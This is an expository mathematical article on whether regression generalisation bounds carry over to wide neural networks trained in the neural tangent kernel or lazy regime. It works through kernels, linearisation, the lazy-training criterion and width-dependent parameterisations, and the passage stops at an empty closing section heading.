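# Do generalisation bounds for linear and kernel regression carry over to wide neural networks in the neural tangent kernel regime?

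## The network, its linear approximation and kernel regression

A generalisation bound is a proved upper limit on a predictor's error on new data, usually as a function of the number of training examples. For linear regression and kernel regression, a more flexible extension of it, statisticians can often give the exact rate at which the error falls as data accumulate, and in some settings the error itself up to a vanishing correction. They know much less about the error of neural networks, because a network's output depends nonlinearly on its weights, training minimises a non-convex loss, and the final weights vary with the starting point and the details of the algorithm.

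Under some scalings, a very wide network trained by gradient descent fits its data while each weight hardly moves. The network is then close to a linear model with one fixed feature per weight, and training it amounts to kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel (NTK). A bound proved for kernel regression may then also hold for the network. Whether it does depends on how much the two predictors differ on inputs outside the training set and on how small the bound is.

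### Regression with noise

Suppose there are $n$ training examples. Each consists of an input $x_i$, a vector of $d$ numbers, and a label

$$y_i = f^*(x_i) + \varepsilon_i ,$$

where $f^*$ is the regression function (the average label at a given input) and the noise $\varepsilon_i$ has mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. A learning method turns the examples into a predictor $\hat f$. To measure its error, write $\|g\|$ for the root-mean-square size of a function on new inputs, so that $\|g\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\, g(x)^2$ with $x$ a fresh draw from the distribution of the training inputs. The noise in a fresh label has nothing to do with $\hat f$, so the expected squared error on a new example splits in two:

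$$\mathbb{E}\,(y-\hat f(x))^2 = \|\hat f - f^*\|^2 + \tau^2 .$$

No method can reduce $\tau^2$. The other term, the mean squared distance between the predictor and the regression function, is the excess risk, which most bounds in this subject limit.

In linear regression the predictor is a weighted sum of features, $\hat f(x) = \theta\cdot\phi(x)$, where a fixed recipe turns each input into a list $\phi(x)$ of $p$ numbers. The features can be as nonlinear as one likes; "linear" refers to the weights $\theta$. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise

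$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big(y_i-\theta\cdot\phi(x_i)\big)^2 + \lambda\|\theta\|_2^2 .$$

The penalty $\lambda$ pulls the weights towards zero. This makes the fit systematically too flat, which adds bias, but also less sensitive to noise in the labels, which reduces variance. In *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023) split the excess risk, averaged over the noise, exactly into a bias term and a variance term.

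With more features than examples, many weight vectors usually fit every label exactly. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, the ridge regression solution approaches the one with the smallest norm, the minimum-norm interpolant. Gradient descent from zero converges to the same weights without a penalty. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) explain in *Deep learning* that every gradient is a combination of the training examples' feature vectors, so the weights stay in the span of those vectors, which contains only one interpolating solution. Suppose the only training example has features $(1,2)$ and label 5. The weights $(5,0)$ fit it, as do infinitely many others. But every gradient is a multiple of $(1,2)$, so gradient descent from zero converges to the weights $(1,2)$, whose norm is 2.24, compared with 5 for $(5,0)$.

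In that toy case, the feature that is twice as large supplies four of the five units of output. Minimum-norm fits generally rely more on larger features. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, illustrate this by fitting curves such as tanh with Legendre polynomials. With the usual normalisation of these polynomials, the high-degree ones are smaller on the data, so the minimum-norm fit uses low degrees for most of the curve and high degrees mainly for the remainder.

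### Kernels

One can compute the ridge predictor without ever writing the features down. Some algebra turns it into

$$\hat f_\lambda(x) = k(x,X)\,(K+n\lambda I)^{-1}y, \qquad k(x,x')=\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x').$$

Here $k$ is the kernel, $K$ is the $n\times n$ matrix of kernel values between pairs of training inputs, $k(x,X)$ is the row of kernel values between $x$ and each training input, and $y$ is the column of labels. The predictor depends on the features only through their inner products, so there may be infinitely many features. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives the minimum-norm interpolant, $k(x,X)K^{-1}y$, provided $K$ is invertible.

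A case with two data points is small enough to do by hand. Let the inputs be single numbers and let $k(x,x')=e^{-|x-x'|}$, the Laplace kernel. The training inputs are 0 and 1, with labels 2 and 0. The matrix $K$ has ones on its diagonal and $e^{-1}\approx 0.368$ off it, and solving for the interpolant gives

$$\hat f(x) = 2.313\,e^{-|x|} - 0.851\,e^{-|x-1|} .$$

The interpolant equals 2 at the first input and 0 at the second. Halfway between them it equals 0.887, a little below the straight line. Bartlett and colleagues compare the interpolant for this kernel to a rope hanging from nails at the heights of the labels. Suppose that the true regression function is 1 everywhere, so that the labels contain noise of $+1$ and $-1$, and that new inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The excess risk of the interpolant is then 0.329. Ridge regression with $\lambda=0.25$ follows the noise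 less closely, with fitted values of 1.29 and 0.17 at the two inputs, which lowers the excess risk to 0.206.

The functions that a kernel $k$ can represent form its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. This space contains all finite sums $\sum_i c_i\,k(x,z_i)$ with any centres $z_i$. The squared norm of such a sum is $\sum_{i,j}c_ic_j\,k(z_i,z_j)$, and the space also includes the limits of sequences of sums that converge in this norm. The RKHS norm is the function-space version of $\|\theta\|_2$. Kernel ridge regression penalises it, and the minimum-norm interpolant has the smallest RKHS norm of all functions in the space that pass through every label. In the example, the interpolant has norm 2.15 and the ridge fit has norm 1.33.

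Proofs of convergence rates mostly work with a different description of the same space. Under mild conditions a kernel has an expansion

$$k(x,x')=\sum_{j\ge1}\mu_j\,\psi_j(x)\,\psi_j(x'),$$

in which the eigenfunctions $\psi_j$ are mutually orthogonal, each with mean square 1 over the input distribution, and the eigenvalues $\mu_j$ decrease towards zero. A function $f=\sum_j c_j\psi_j$ belongs to the RKHS exactly when $\sum_j c_j^2/\mu_j$ is finite, and that sum is its squared norm. Components along small eigenvalues are expensive. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks*, set out the two numbers on which the classical rates depend. One is the eigenvalue decay exponent $b$, with $\mu_j$ shrinking like $j^{-b}$. The other is the smoothness $s$ of the target, for which $\sum_j c_j^2/\mu_j^{\,s}$ must be finite. Smoothness $s=1$ means that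 the target lies in the RKHS, and a smaller $s$ means a rougher target. With $b=2$, a target with coefficients $c_j=1/j$ has smoothness only up to one half and lies outside the space, while $c_j=1/j^2$ allows any $s$ below 1.5 and lies comfortably inside. So "smooth" here is always relative to a kernel, and the same target can be smooth for one and rough for another.

### The network as a linear model

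A network with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons (its width) computes

$$f(x;\theta)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}a_r\,\sigma(w_r\cdot x).$$

Each neuron has a vector $w_r$ of $d$ input weights and one output weight $a_r$, and $\theta$ stands for all $m(d+1)$ of them together. The function $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinearity, for instance the ReLU, $\sigma(u)=\max(u,0)$. Training starts from random weights $\theta_0$, with entries $a_r^0$ and $w_r^0$. (The factor $1/\sqrt m$ is one choice of scale among several, and everything below depends on that choice.) The derivatives with respect to the weights are

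$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_r}=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\,\sigma(w_r\cdot x),\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_r}=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\,a_r\,\sigma'(w_r\cdot x)\,x .$$

Now expand the network to first order in the weights around $\theta_0$. The result is the linearised model:

$$f_{\rm lin}(x;\theta)=f(x;\theta_0)+\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r}(a_r-a_r^0)\,\sigma(w_r^0\cdot x)+\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_r a_r^0\,\sigma'(w_r^0\cdot x)\,(w_r-w_r^0)\cdot x .$$

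Quantities with a superscript 0 keep their starting values. The only unknown is the displacement $\theta-\theta_0$, which enters linearly, so this is linear regression. Its $m(d+1)$ features are the gradients just computed, evaluated at the starting weights.

The linearised model is still a nonlinear function of the input. With ReLU neurons, each $w_r^0$ cuts the input space in two along the plane $w_r^0\cdot x=0$. Training the linearised model can change the function on either side of each cut and make it discontinuous there, but the cuts stay where the random draw put them. In the actual network, the cuts move with the weights. Feature learning, in which the tangent kernel changes substantially to suit the data, would appear as cuts moving to useful places. In lazy training, the network stays close to its linearised model until training stops, so the cuts don't move enough to matter.

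Since the linearised model is linear regression, it has a kernel, the inner product of the gradients at two inputs:

$$k_0(x,x')=\frac1m\sum_r\sigma(w_r^0\cdot x)\,\sigma(w_r^0\cdot x')+\frac{x\cdot x'}{m}\sum_r (a_r^0)^2\,\sigma'(w_r^0\cdot x)\,\sigma'(w_r^0\cdot x').$$

This is the neural tangent kernel at finite width. Bartlett and colleagues analyse the case in which the output weights stay fixed at $+1$ or $-1$, which leaves only the second sum. For ReLU neurons, this sum is the inner product of the two inputs times the fraction of neurons that are active on both. If the $w_r^0$ point in random directions, a neuron is active on both inputs with probability $(\pi-\varphi)/2\pi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between them. Two inputs of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees thus have an average kernel value of $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13\approx0.167$. Across random draws of the weights, the standard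 deviation of this value is about 0.024 with 100 independent neurons and about 0.0024 with 10,000. As the width grows, the kernel converges to a deterministic limit, the infinite-width kernel. Regression theorems usually concern this limiting kernel, whereas an actual network has the finite-width one, which differs a little at every initialisation.

### Training as kernel gradient flow

It remains to connect this kernel with what training does. Take the squared loss

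$$L(\theta)=\frac1{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i;\theta)-y_i\big)^2$$

and gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, in which the weights move continuously along $-\nabla L$:

$$\frac{d\theta_t}{dt}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i;\theta_t)-y_i\big)\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta_t).$$

By the chain rule, the output at any input $x$, in the training set or not, changes at the rate $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_t)\cdot d\theta_t/dt$. Substituting gives

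$$\frac{d}{dt}f(x;\theta_t)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n k_t(x,x_i)\,\big(f(x_i;\theta_t)-y_i\big),$$

where $k_t$ is the tangent kernel at the current weights. Nothing in this derivation is an approximation, and width has not come into it. It holds for any network with differentiable output: an error on example $i$ moves the prediction at $x$ in proportion to $k_t(x,x_i)$. Collect the outputs on the training inputs into a vector $u_t$, and the equation becomes

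$$\frac{du_t}{dt}=-\frac1n K_t\,(u_t-y).$$

The difficulty is all in the subscript on $K_t$. The kernel depends on the weights, the weights depend on the errors so far, and in general nobody can solve the system in closed form. If the kernel keeps its starting value $K$ throughout, the equation is linear and its solution is immediate, $u_t-y=e^{-Kt/n}(u_0-y)$. Along an eigenvector of $K$ with eigenvalue $\kappa$, the error shrinks by the factor $e^{-\kappa t/n}$. Putting this into the equation for a general $x$ and integrating over time gives the predictor everywhere:

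$$f_t(x)=f_0(x)+k(x,X)\,K^{-1}\big(I-e^{-Kt/n}\big)(y-u_0).$$

When the starting output is zero this reduces to

$$f_t(x)=k(x,X)\,K^{-1}\big(I-e^{-Kt/n}\big)\,y ,$$

which is exactly what statisticians call kernel gradient flow, an estimator that Li and colleagues define with no reference to networks. As $t$ grows it tends to the minimum-norm interpolant. Stopped earlier, it behaves much like ridge regression. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\kappa$, the flow has recovered a fraction $1-e^{-\kappa t/n}$ of the labels by time $t$, where ridge regression recovers $\kappa/(\kappa+n\lambda)$, so that the stopping time plays the part of $1/\lambda$.

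In the two-point example, the matrix $K$ has eigenvalue 1.368 along $(1,1)$ and 0.632 along $(1,-1)$. The labels $(2,0)$ are the sum of these two vectors, and since the true function is 1 everywhere, $(1,1)$ is the signal and $(1,-1)$ is the noise. At $t=2$ the flow has fitted 75% of the signal and 47% of the noise. Its excess risk is 0.168, about half of what it becomes if training runs to the end. Early stopping helped because the signal happened to lie along the larger eigenvalue, which is the alignment that the smoothness condition above describes. Had the true values been 1 and $-1$, with noise of $+1$ on both, the flow stopped at $t=2$ would have fitted more of the noise than of the signal.

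With the $1/\sqrt m$ scale and independent random weights, the untrained network $f_0$ is a random function whose size does not shrink as the width grows. Training cancels it at the training inputs but only partly elsewhere. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) keeps the remainder as a separate term in the prediction. This term adds error that increasing the width does not remove, and a regression theorem about a predictor that starts at zero does not cover it. The usual remedy, which Bartlett and colleagues use, is mirrored initialisation. It draws half the neurons at random, then copies their input weights to the other half and gives the copies output weights of opposite sign. The outputs cancel in pairs, so the untrained network is zero everywhere. The kernel does not cancel, because each neuron contributes a product of two gradients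 and the sign drops out.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* and proved that, for fully connected networks of any depth, it becomes deterministic at initialisation and stays constant during training as the hidden layers widen without limit. In the first version of *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) argued that this effect, which they call lazy training, depends less on width than on a choice of scale, often an implicit one. They argued that essentially any differentiable model shows it at the right scale if its initial output is near zero. Lee and colleagues then proved that, below a threshold learning rate, the weights of a wide network stay close to those of its linearised model throughout training, and they found close agreement in experiments with networks of practical size. In a review, *Deep Learning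 Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) call the framework elegant but conceptually limited, because a kernel that never changes cannot describe feature learning.

### The error inequality

Let $f_{\rm net}$ be the trained network and $f_{\rm ker}$ the kernel predictor trained on the same data for the same time. Call $\|f_{\rm net}-f_{\rm ker}\|$, their root-mean-square distance on new inputs, the network-to-kernel gap. The network's error is the sum of two differences, $f_{\rm net}-f^*=(f_{\rm net}-f_{\rm ker})+(f_{\rm ker}-f^*)$, and the triangle inequality gives

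$$\|f_{\rm net}-f^*\|\;\le\;\|f_{\rm ker}-f^*\|+\|f_{\rm net}-f_{\rm ker}\| .$$

The network's root-mean-square error is at most the kernel predictor's plus the gap between the two predictors. Adding an upper limit on the kernel predictor's error to an upper limit on the gap therefore gives an upper limit on the network's error. The argument is appealing because it needs no further theory of networks.

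For the kernel predictor's bound to be useful for the network, the gap between the two predictors must be small compared with the square root of that bound. Suppose a theorem gives the kernel predictor an excess risk of $n^{-2/3}$, and the gap is 0.05. At $n=1000$, the kernel's root error is 0.1 and the network's is at most 0.15, so the network's bound is 2.25 times the kernel's, which is tolerable. At $n=1{,}000{,}000$, the kernel's root error is 0.01 and the network's is at most 0.06, so the network's bound is 36 times the kernel's. With still more data, the network's bound approaches 0.0025 while the kernel's keeps falling. A convergence rate therefore carries over only if the gap shrinks at least as fast as the square root of the excess risk, and a result with an exact constant carries over only if the gap shrinks strictly faster. In practice, the width has to grow with the number of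 examples, at a speed that depends on the theorem being transferred.

Published statements of the equivalence do not always have this form. Li and colleagues cite a result for two-layer ReLU networks that does: for any tolerance $\varepsilon$, a sufficiently wide network stays within $\varepsilon$ of kernel gradient flow at all inputs and all times, with high probability over the starting weights. One can then make $\varepsilon$ as small as the bound requires by widening the network. Misiakiewicz and Montanari use the same triangle inequality, but in their informal version the gap is small compared with the size of the network's output, which can be a much weaker condition. For example, if the output has typical size 1, the gap is 0.1 and the kernel's excess risk is 0.01, the network's excess risk could reach 0.04, four times the kernel's, even though the gap is only a tenth of the output.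 Label noise can make the difference harder to see. With noise variance 1, the total test error would be 1.01 for the kernel and at most 1.04 for the network, so an experiment that compared only test errors would show near-perfect agreement.

A regression bound usually holds with high probability over the training data, while a bound on the gap between the network's predictions and the regression's holds with high probability over both the data and the starting weights. The probability that either bound fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities, so they can be combined when both probabilities are small. Bounding the average excess risk is harder, because a rare initialisation on which the network predicts very badly can greatly increase the average. This requires a bound on the average squared gap or a cap on the network's output.

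Exchanging the roles of the two predictors gives the inequality in reverse:

$$\|f_{\rm net}-f^*\|\;\ge\;\|f_{\rm ker}-f^*\|-\|f_{\rm net}-f_{\rm ker}\| .$$

Lower bounds therefore carry over to the network under the same conditions as upper bounds. If a theorem proves that the kernel predictor's root error is at least 0.5 on some problem, and the gap is 0.05, then the network's root error is at least 0.45, however many weights it has and however well it fits the training set.

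## Choosing a scale at which the weights barely move

Any smooth network follows its linearised model for the first few gradient steps, because its weights have barely moved. Chizat and colleagues derive a simple condition under which it still does so when training stops. One can meet this condition by adjusting the scale of the output, which only requires multiplying the network by a constant.

### A criterion from one gradient step

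Let $f(\theta)$ be the list of the model's outputs on the $n$ training inputs, and let $\|\cdot\|_n$ be the root-mean-square of such a list. The squared loss is then $L=\tfrac12\|f(\theta)-y\|_n^2$. Let $\|Df\|$ be the most the outputs can change per unit change in the weights, and $\|D^2f\|$ the most the derivative $Df$ can change per unit change in the weights.

A gradient step of small size $\eta$ moves the weights by $\eta\|\nabla L\|$. The loss falls by a fraction $\eta\|\nabla L\|^2/L$ of itself, and the derivative changes by a fraction of at most $\eta\|\nabla L\|\,\|D^2f\|/\|Df\|$. Training is lazy if the loss falls a long way before the derivative has changed much, which requires

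$$\frac{\|\nabla L\|}{L}\gg\frac{\|D^2f\|}{\|Df\|}.$$

For the squared loss, $\|\nabla L\|$ is roughly $\|Df\|\cdot\|f-y\|_n$. Substituting this and dropping a factor of 2 gives the criterion of Chizat and colleagues:

$$\rho=\|f(\theta_0)-y\|_n\;\frac{\|D^2f(\theta_0)\|}{\|Df(\theta_0)\|^2}\ll1 .$$

The quantity $\rho = e\,\|D^2f\|/\|Df\|^2$ estimates how much the features will have changed by the time the model fits its labels. To remove an error of size $e$, the weights have to move a distance of about $e/\|Df\|$, and over that distance the derivative changes by a fraction of about $\rho$.

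The estimate is optimistic in assuming that the error lies in the direction in which the outputs move most easily. The weights must move farther to remove an error along an eigenvector of the kernel matrix with a small eigenvalue, which matters below when training runs to the end. A small $\rho$ is sufficient for lazy training, but a network with a large $\rho$ may still train lazily.

A model with one weight illustrates the criterion. Let $f(w)=(w^2-1)/2$, with $w=1$ at the start and a single training label of 1. The starting output is 0, the first and second derivatives equal 1, and $\rho=1$. To fit the label, the weight must reach $\sqrt3\approx1.73$, where the tangent kernel, here $w^2$, has tripled. The linearised model reaches $w=2$. If the output is multiplied by 100, the weight only has to reach 1.00995, the linearised model reaches 1.01, and the kernel grows by 2%.

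### Why the starting output must be near zero

Multiplying a model by $\alpha$ multiplies both derivatives by $\alpha$. The second derivative appears once in the criterion and the first derivative twice, so

$$\rho_\alpha=\frac1\alpha\,\|\alpha f(\theta_0)-y\|_n\,\frac{\|D^2f(\theta_0)\|}{\|Df(\theta_0)\|^2}.$$

If the starting output is zero, the criterion $\rho_\alpha$ falls as $1/\alpha$. Otherwise the initial error grows roughly in proportion to $\alpha$, and $\rho_\alpha$ levels off at $\|f(\theta_0)\|_n\|D^2f\|/\|Df\|^2$. For example, if the starting output and labels have size 1 and $\|D^2f\|/\|Df\|^2$ is 0.5, then at $\alpha=100$ the criterion is about 0.5, compared with 0.005 for a model that starts at zero.

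A network can be given zero output at the start by mirrored initialisation or by training $f(\theta)-f(\theta_0)$, the network minus its untrained copy, which has the same derivative at the start. Bartlett and colleagues put a factor $\alpha/\sqrt m$ in front of a two-layer network with fixed output weights and compare ordinary random initial weights with mirrored ones. With ordinary random weights, their bound on the gap between the network and the kernel stops improving once $\alpha$ is much larger than 1. With mirrored weights, the gap falls like $1/\alpha$, even for a network with only somewhat more weights than it needs to fit the data.

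In many networks the size of the starting weights does the same job as an explicit factor. Suppose that multiplying all the weights by $\lambda$ multiplies the output by $\lambda^q$. A ReLU network with $q$ layers and no bias terms has this property. Scaling up the starting weights by $\lambda$ then multiplies the first derivative by $\lambda^{q-1}$ and the second by $\lambda^{q-2}$, and the criterion changes by

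$$\frac{\lambda^{q-2}}{\lambda^{2(q-1)}}=\lambda^{-q},$$

again provided that the starting output stays bounded. A two-layer network whose starting weights are ten times larger has a $\rho$ a hundred times smaller. Someone who changes the variance of the initial weights may thus push a network into the lazy regime without meaning to.

### How close, and for how long

The criterion comes from a single training step, whereas the theorems of Chizat and colleagues cover whole training runs by gradient flow on the loss divided by $\alpha^2$. The division changes only the speed of training. It cancels the speed-up from multiplying the output by $\alpha$, which multiplies the tangent kernel by $\alpha^2$. The theorems assume that the model's derivative changes smoothly with the weights, so they formally exclude ReLU networks.

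If the starting output is zero, the weights move by order $1/\alpha$ over a fixed time horizon. They differ from the weights of the linearised model by order $1/\alpha^2$, and the outputs of the two models differ by order $1/\alpha$. This holds even if the loss is not convex. In the one-weight example, the outputs of the two models at time 1 differ by 0.23 for $\alpha=1$, 0.027 for $\alpha=10$ and 0.0027 for $\alpha=100$.

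The hidden constants can grow exponentially with the time horizon. For the squared loss, Chizat and colleagues replace this with quadratic growth. After the equivalent of $N$ gradient descent steps, the difference between the two models' training outputs, relative to the initial error, is at most $N^2\rho_\alpha$, where $\rho_\alpha$ now uses the largest slopes and rates of change in a small ball around the starting weights. The proof has three steps:

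1. Under the squared loss the training error never increases, so the weights move at a limited speed and their distance from the start grows at most linearly with time.
2. The tangent kernel drifts in proportion to that distance.
3. Only this drift can widen the gap between the two models, because the rest of the dynamics involves a kernel matrix without negative eigenvalues and can only shrink it. Adding up a linearly growing drift gives a gap that grows with the square of time.

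With $\rho_\alpha=10^{-4}$, the bound is 1% after 10 steps but a useless 100% after 100 steps. A kernel generalisation bound for early-stopped training needs the network to stay close to its kernel approximation only until the stopping time, but if that time grows with $n$, $\alpha$ must grow too.

To use a bound for the minimum-norm interpolant, the network and its linearisation must stay close for all time, which requires stronger conditions. The loss must be strongly convex in the outputs, as the squared loss is. Small changes in the weights must be able to move the training outputs in every direction through the matrix $Df(\theta_0)$, so the network needs at least as many weights as examples and an invertible kernel matrix. Finally, $\alpha$ must exceed a threshold. While the weights stay within a certain radius of the start, the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix keeps at least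 a quarter of its initial value, so the error decays exponentially. This decay limits the total distance the weights can travel to order $1/\alpha$. For large enough $\alpha$, that distance is shorter than the radius, so the weights stay within it for all time. The outputs of the two models then differ by order $1/\alpha$ at every time, and their weights by order $\log\alpha/\alpha^2$.

For the squared loss and a zero start, the threshold works out as

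$$\alpha>32\,\rho\left(\frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}}\right)^3,$$

where $\rho$ is the criterion before rescaling, with the largest rate of change of $Df$ in place of $\|D^2f(\theta_0)\|$, and $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ are the extreme singular values of $Df(\theta_0)$. Their squares are the extreme eigenvalues of the kernel matrix, up to a common factor. If those eigenvalues differ by a factor of 10,000, which is unremarkable for a kernel whose eigenvalues decay like a power, then the threshold is 32 million times $\rho$. The theorem only promises that this is enough, and much less may do. Still, "far below 1" is a weak guide to what an interpolating network needs.

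These theorems compare outputs on the training inputs, but the error inequality requires the gap on new inputs, which Chizat and colleagues bound in an appendix. This gap has two parts. One is the error of the Taylor expansion, which is about $\alpha$ times the squared distance the weights have moved, and hence of order $1/\alpha$. The other comes from the difference between the two sets of weights and is of order $\alpha\cdot\log\alpha/\alpha^2=\log\alpha/\alpha$. Both vanish as $\alpha$ grows, uniformly over any set of inputs on which the gradient is bounded and changes at a bounded rate.

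A large $\alpha$ keeps the network close to its own linearised model, but the random differences between that model's kernel and the infinite-width kernel shrink only as width grows. A large $\alpha$ is therefore enough to apply a regression theorem that holds for any fixed features, but applying one about the infinite-width kernel also requires a large width.

With fewer weights than examples, the linearised model generally cannot fit every label. Chizat and colleagues prove that gradient flow with a large $\alpha$ still converges exponentially fast, but to a local minimum, if the initial output is zero, the loss is strongly convex and the rank of the derivative stays constant near the initial weights. Weights further away may fit better, but lazy training does not reach them. The result also covers training on the population loss, where no finite network has enough weights to produce every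 function.

### Width and the output factor

Width enters through the criterion. Take a two-layer network that multiplies the sum of its neurons' outputs by a factor $\alpha_m$, and draw each neuron independently so that its average output is zero. The sizes in the criterion are then easy to work out:

- The starting output is a sum of $m$ random terms that partly cancel, so its size is about $\alpha_m\sqrt m$.
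- The squared first derivative adds up over neurons without cancelling and comes to about $m\,\alpha_m^2$.
- The second derivative doesn't add up, because no two neurons share a weight, and stays at about $\alpha_m$.

For labels of size 1, and up to constants, this gives

$$\rho\;\lesssim\;\frac{(\alpha_m\sqrt m+1)\,\alpha_m}{m\,\alpha_m^2}=\frac1{\sqrt m}+\frac1{m\,\alpha_m}.$$

The table evaluates the right-hand side for three choices of factor.

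| Width $m$ | $\alpha_m=1/\sqrt m$ | $\alpha_m=m^{-3/4}$ | $\alpha_m=1/m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.42 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 1.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.033 | 1.001 |

Any factor for which $m\alpha_m$ grows without limit eventually leads to lazy training, though $m^{-3/4}$ does so slowly. The network in the previous section uses $1/\sqrt m$, which is why "wide" and "lazy" are so often used as synonyms. With $1/m$, $m\alpha_m$ equals 1 at every width, so widening the network does not help meet the criterion.

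Mean-field theory is needed to prove that networks with a factor $1/m$ learn features, because the criterion behind the last column is only sufficient. With this factor the output is an average over neurons, and in the infinite-width limit it depends only on the distribution of the neurons' weights, which evolves according to a partial differential equation. Bartlett and colleagues give the tangent kernel in this limit. Its formula is the same as before, except that the average is over the current distribution of weights instead of the initial one. So the kernel changes as the weights do, although the network still follows its initial kernel for a short time at the start of training.

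They also bound how far the weights move. In the linear regime, the typical movement of a neuron's input weights, relative to their starting size, is at most a constant times $\sqrt{n/(md)}$ when the output factor is $1/\sqrt m$. With 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions, the square root is 0.1 at a width of 10,000 and 0.01 at a width of a million. In the mean-field limit, the largest relative movement over training lies between constant multiples of $\sqrt{d/n}$ and $\sqrt{n/d}$, which are 0.1 and 10 in this example and don't depend on the width. These values differ by a factor of 100, but the lower bound is enough to rule out lazy training at infinite width.

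### Learning rates that depend on the width

The regime depends on how the learning rate scales with the width, as well as on the output factor. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) classify the possible scalings for fully connected networks of any depth. Each layer has a fixed factor and a starting variance, both powers of the width, and the learning rate is a third power. Moving a power of the width from a layer's fixed factor to its variance leaves the untrained network unchanged but alters the gradients, and hence the speed at which that layer trains, so the starting function alone does not determine the regime.

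In the standard parameterisation, the default in common software, the output is a weighted sum of $m$ hidden activations, each of order 1, with no scaling factor in front. A gradient step on the output weights changes the output by roughly the learning rate times the error times $m$. At a width of 10,000, a learning rate of 0.01 therefore changes the output by about 100 times the error. To keep the output finite as the network widens, the learning rate must shrink like $1/m$, and at that rate each hidden activation changes only by order $1/\sqrt m$. The standard parameterisation therefore also becomes kernel regression at infinite width, although the finite networks used in practice do learn features.

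| Parameterisation | Learning rate | Starting output | Change in hidden activations | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $\propto 1/m$ | order 1 | $1/\sqrt m$ | kernel |
| Neural tangent | constant | order 1 | $1/\sqrt m$ | kernel |
| Mean-field (one hidden layer) | $\propto m$ | $1/\sqrt m$ | order 1 | feature learning |
| Maximal update | constant | $1/\sqrt m$ | order 1 | feature learning |

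The last row is Yang and Hu's own proposal. It starts from the standard parameterisation, divides the output by a further $\sqrt m$ and makes the first layer learn faster, so that every layer changes as much as possible without the outputs blowing up. For one hidden layer, it is equivalent to the mean-field scaling.

Their main theorem is that, for every choice in this family where training neither diverges nor leaves the network's output unchanged, either the last hidden layer's activations change by order 1 in the limit or the network follows kernel gradient descent, but not both. The proof assumes tanh or a smooth approximation of ReLU, and a number of training steps that does not grow with the width. The theorem also implies that the output must start at zero in any feature-learning limit. Lazy training with a large output factor needs a zero starting output too, so starting at zero does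 not show which regime a network is in.

Yang and Hu show that, in the kernel limit, a pretrained network is no better a starting point for a new task than a random one, because training does not change the randomly initialised features.

### What recent work makes of the choice

The lazy regime is the obvious choice for applying a regression bound, but much of the field has moved away from it. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, conclude that the kernel limit is probably the wrong infinite-width limit to study, since hidden representations do not change in it. They illustrate the two regimes with a network of 200 neurons whose output is multiplied by $\alpha/200$. At $\alpha=0.1$ the neurons' weights grow and cluster around the directions that generated the labels, and at $\alpha=30$ they barely move while the loss falls. The criterion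 above gives about 10 for the first setting and 0.1 for the second. Simon and colleagues do mention one realistic setting that may be close to linear, the fine-tuning of language models.

*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) disputes the usual terminology by defining features that do evolve in the lazy limit. It argues that although each neuron's contribution vanishes in that limit, the number of paths through the network grows fast enough for the contributions to add up. This definition may be useful, but it doesn't affect whether regression bounds transfer, which depends on whether the tangent kernel stays constant.

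In *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) find that, in a solvable model, how much lazy training hurts performance depends on the smoothness $s$ of the target relative to the network's initial kernel. With fresh data at every step and a large enough model, the lazy error falls with training time like $t^{-s}$. With feature learning, the error falls like $t^{-2s/(1+s)}$ when $s<1$, but the exponent doesn't improve when $s>1$, where the target lies inside the RKHS. For $s=0.5$ and a million steps, the error is roughly 0.0001 with feature learning and 0.001 without it. They add that real datasets tend to have $s<1$. The disadvantage of lazy training can be much larger when the input dimension is high. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) notes that with about as many examples as input dimensions, a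 rotation-invariant kernel can learn only the linear part of the target.

But more feature learning is not always better. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) compares ridge regression using a network's original kernel and one altered by early feature learning. The altered kernel has lower bias but higher variance, because it has adapted to one particular sample. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats the regimes as a continuum, set by the absolute and relative scales of the layers' initial weights, and finds that intermediate regimes generalise best for some tasks.

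Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, found the same in image classifiers. They multiplied the output of standard convolutional networks by a range of factors, divided the learning rate by the same factor, and trained every network to at least 99% training accuracy. Test accuracy peaked at an intermediate factor in all the architectures and datasets they tried. In one case on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, accuracy rose from 53.57% with the default factor of 1 to a peak of 59.76% with a factor of 1/16. For a two-layer network, they trace the peak to a trade-off between overfitting, when the factor is large, and neurons aligning too closely with directions specific to the training sample before the loss has fallen much, when it is very small. Their best factor was below the default, while the lazy regime lies above it, so in these networks a larger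 factor would have made a kernel bound easier to apply and the classifier worse.

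## Bounding the gap between the trained network and kernel regression

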